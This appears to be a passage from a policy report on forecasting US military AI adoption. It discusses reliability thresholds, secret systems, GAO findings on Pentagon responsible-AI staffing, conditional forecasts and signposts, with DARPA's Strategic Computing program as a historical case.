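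Restricted access to military data also causes delays. Many of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who worked on the Navy's system had no security clearances, so they developed it with invented data. They delivered a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it performed. This worked, but a mistake that showed up only with real data could take six months to correct. Lost communications can delay use further. If the best model runs in a data centre, a unit whose radio is jammed has to use whatever fits on its own vehicle, so a forecast based on the best model will be too early for that unit.

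### Reliability beyond 50%

Most discussion of task horizons concerns agents that fail half the time. Some military users can accept that failure rate, such as a unit with enough cheap drones to send two at each target. Others, such as an officer who wants an agent to order ammunition without anyone checking the order, need a much lower failure rate.

Requiring higher reliability pushes the forecast date back. Suppose an agent has just reached a 50% success rate on tasks of some length, and its task horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023. How long it takes to do the same tasks more reliably depends on how success falls with task length. The table compares a constant failure rate with a shallower logistic curve (β = 0.6), which better fits the typical gap between 50% and 80% horizons.

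| Success rate required | Wait with a constant failure rate | Wait with the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 3.4 years | 6 years |

These waits are rough estimates, since nobody has measured horizons at 99%. But they suggest that a demanding user could expect to wait several years longer than a tolerant one for the same capability, even if progress stays fast.

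Proving that an agent is reliable takes time too. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need about 300 successes without a failure. If each test were a month-long field exercise, running them one after another would take 25 years. Testers can use simulations instead, but they must then show that success in simulation carries over to the field. A commander will probably accept an agent on much less evidence, so the date of adoption will depend partly on how much risk the commander will tolerate.

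### Hidden systems

Laboratories keep some of their best systems private for months, and armed forces keep theirs secret for much longer, so a forecast that uses only public models will tend to put the capability date too late. One policy option that the Federation of American Scientists drew up after the 2025 Capitol meeting on AGI would set up trusted channels for leading AI developers to share information with the government. The channels are meant to make officials more aware of emerging risks, but they could also give forecasters information about unreleased models, which might reduce this error.

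Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In the early 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, alarmed many Americans. Roland and Shiman found that the American lead over Japan in AI grew during the following decade. An analyst who sees little of a rival's programme has to guess, and it is usually safer for a defence ministry to guess high.

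Even the Pentagon's progress is getting harder to see. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the AI office's website now names only its two top officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. Outsiders could once use such details to judge how quickly the department was adopting AI.

### Institutions that lag

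The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has fallen behind its own plan, and had only three of its ten posts filled in February. According to Military Times, GAO's report of October 14, 2026 found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April, and officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during the AI office's reorganisation. KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.

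The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the division's working council a charter, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that some older recommendations are still open. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce and so could not forecast how many AI workers it would need. Nearly three years later, GAO is still asking the department to put someone in charge of identifying them. Without a full count of its AI staff, the department will struggle to estimate how long it needs to train them.

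It is less clear that weak oversight delays adoption. The AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until 2025, when it moved under the research chief. Some analysts feared the move would reduce its influence, but its acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office work much faster. Mapes has an obvious interest in saying so, but Maven has spread quickly this year, even though a source told Vincent that several senior posts in the office are empty.

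GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption. That may be true over several years, because a bad failure can set a programme back. In the short run, a shortage of overseers could just as easily speed up fielding, since fewer people would ask for tests. Units would then get the software sooner but take longer to learn when they can rely on it. A forecaster who adds two years to every date because of GAO's finding would probably be wrong about when the software is fielded.

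The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation. His adoption-capacity theory holds that armed forces adopt an innovation more slowly when it costs more and when it requires more organisational change. GenAI.mil is cheap for each user and leaves everyone's job in place. A supply agent might also be cheap, but it would take decisions away from officers whose careers depend on making them, so the theory predicts slower adoption. The theory helps to rank capabilities by speed of adoption but does not give dates. Strategic Computing also suggests adding demand as a third factor, since the Army did not want the vehicle even when DARPA was paying for it.

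### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some in Congress saw Strategic Computing as America's answer to the Fifth Generation project. If the United States stayed ahead because it responded, the warning about Japan was useful even though it never came true. But Roland and Shiman note that even some of the programme's supporters think Japan had already chosen the wrong approach. Nobody can now tell how much the American response contributed to the forecast's error.

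The same problem will affect forecasts of AI attacks. If the Pentagon expects thousands of autonomous attacks in 2029 and builds a good defence, the attacks may achieve little or never come. A forecaster who predicted that they would alter outcomes would then look wrong, perhaps because the forecast had prompted the defence.

Forecasts can also turn into targets. Clinton Kelly, who planned DARPA's three applications, asked vision researchers what the vehicle could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were far too cautious and raised their numbers by about 20%. The researchers objected, and they compromised. DARPA then added extra public demonstrations, and the contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing them. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. The vehicle kept passing its tests, so anyone following only the milestones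 would have thought it was on schedule until shortly before DARPA gave up on it.

### What the remedies can fix

A single date forecast in 1983 for "military AI" would have been badly wrong for at least two of DARPA's three applications. Separate forecasts let planners use different evidence for each function and see which service wants the result. But planners cannot forecast a function that nobody has thought of, as DART shows. The forecasts are also less independent than they look. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts for supply, cyber defence and targeting could all be too late, so planners can't count on errors in one to cancel errors in another.

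A **conditional forecast** gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that most brigades will use supply agents by 2034 if Congress pays for field trials in 2028, and the chance if it does not. Conditional forecasts help when a forecast could itself change policy, because they give a separate probability for each policy. They also let forecasters estimate the three parts of the date separately, for example by asking how long adoption will take once the capability exists.

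Readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be promising or poor. The probability that most brigades will use it by 2034 is 60% if it is promising and 10% if it is poor, with or without field trials. Congress funds trials 90% of the time when the technology is promising and 10% of the time when it is poor. The correct conditional forecasts are then 55% with trials and 15% without. An official could conclude that trials raise the chance of adoption by 40 percentage points, although they have no effect on it. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because Congress will either fund the trials or not, and only the forecast for that case can be checked.

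The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government define signposts for advanced AI based on what systems can do in operation. A signpost is most useful when officials decide beforehand how they will respond to it. For example, the Pentagon could agree to pay for a brigade trial once an agent has managed supplies for a month in an exercise with jammed radios.

Indicators reduce the need to predict a date, but they have to appear early enough. If an indicator usually appears two years before attackers are ready, and the defence takes five years to build, a defender who waits for it will be three years late. Indicators also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers will be ready within two years, and the indicator appears in 80% of cases where they will be and 20% where they won't. Seeing it raises the chance to 31%, which may justify a cheap precaution,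 but attackers still probably won't be ready within two years. A rival can hide the evidence, and a contractor whose funding depends on an indicator has the same incentive that Martin Marietta had. Testers can limit the contractor problem by changing the details of the exercise and keeping them secret.

Forecasts of AI have shifted by years within months, so an annual update would often be out of date. The Pentagon's committee must meet at least quarterly and could revise its probabilities each time. Revision cannot correct errors caused by secret systems until some evidence of them leaks, or recover money already spent on a ship.

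Changing the plan with every new forecast can also do harm. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long, and turnover among managers disrupted work that needed years of coordination. Planners would do better to revise the forecast often and change the plan only when a probability crosses the break-even point for a particular decision.

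Someone also has to continue the revisions after the committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. The Pentagon's AI office is the obvious candidate, although it has changed its name and its place in the department since 2025.
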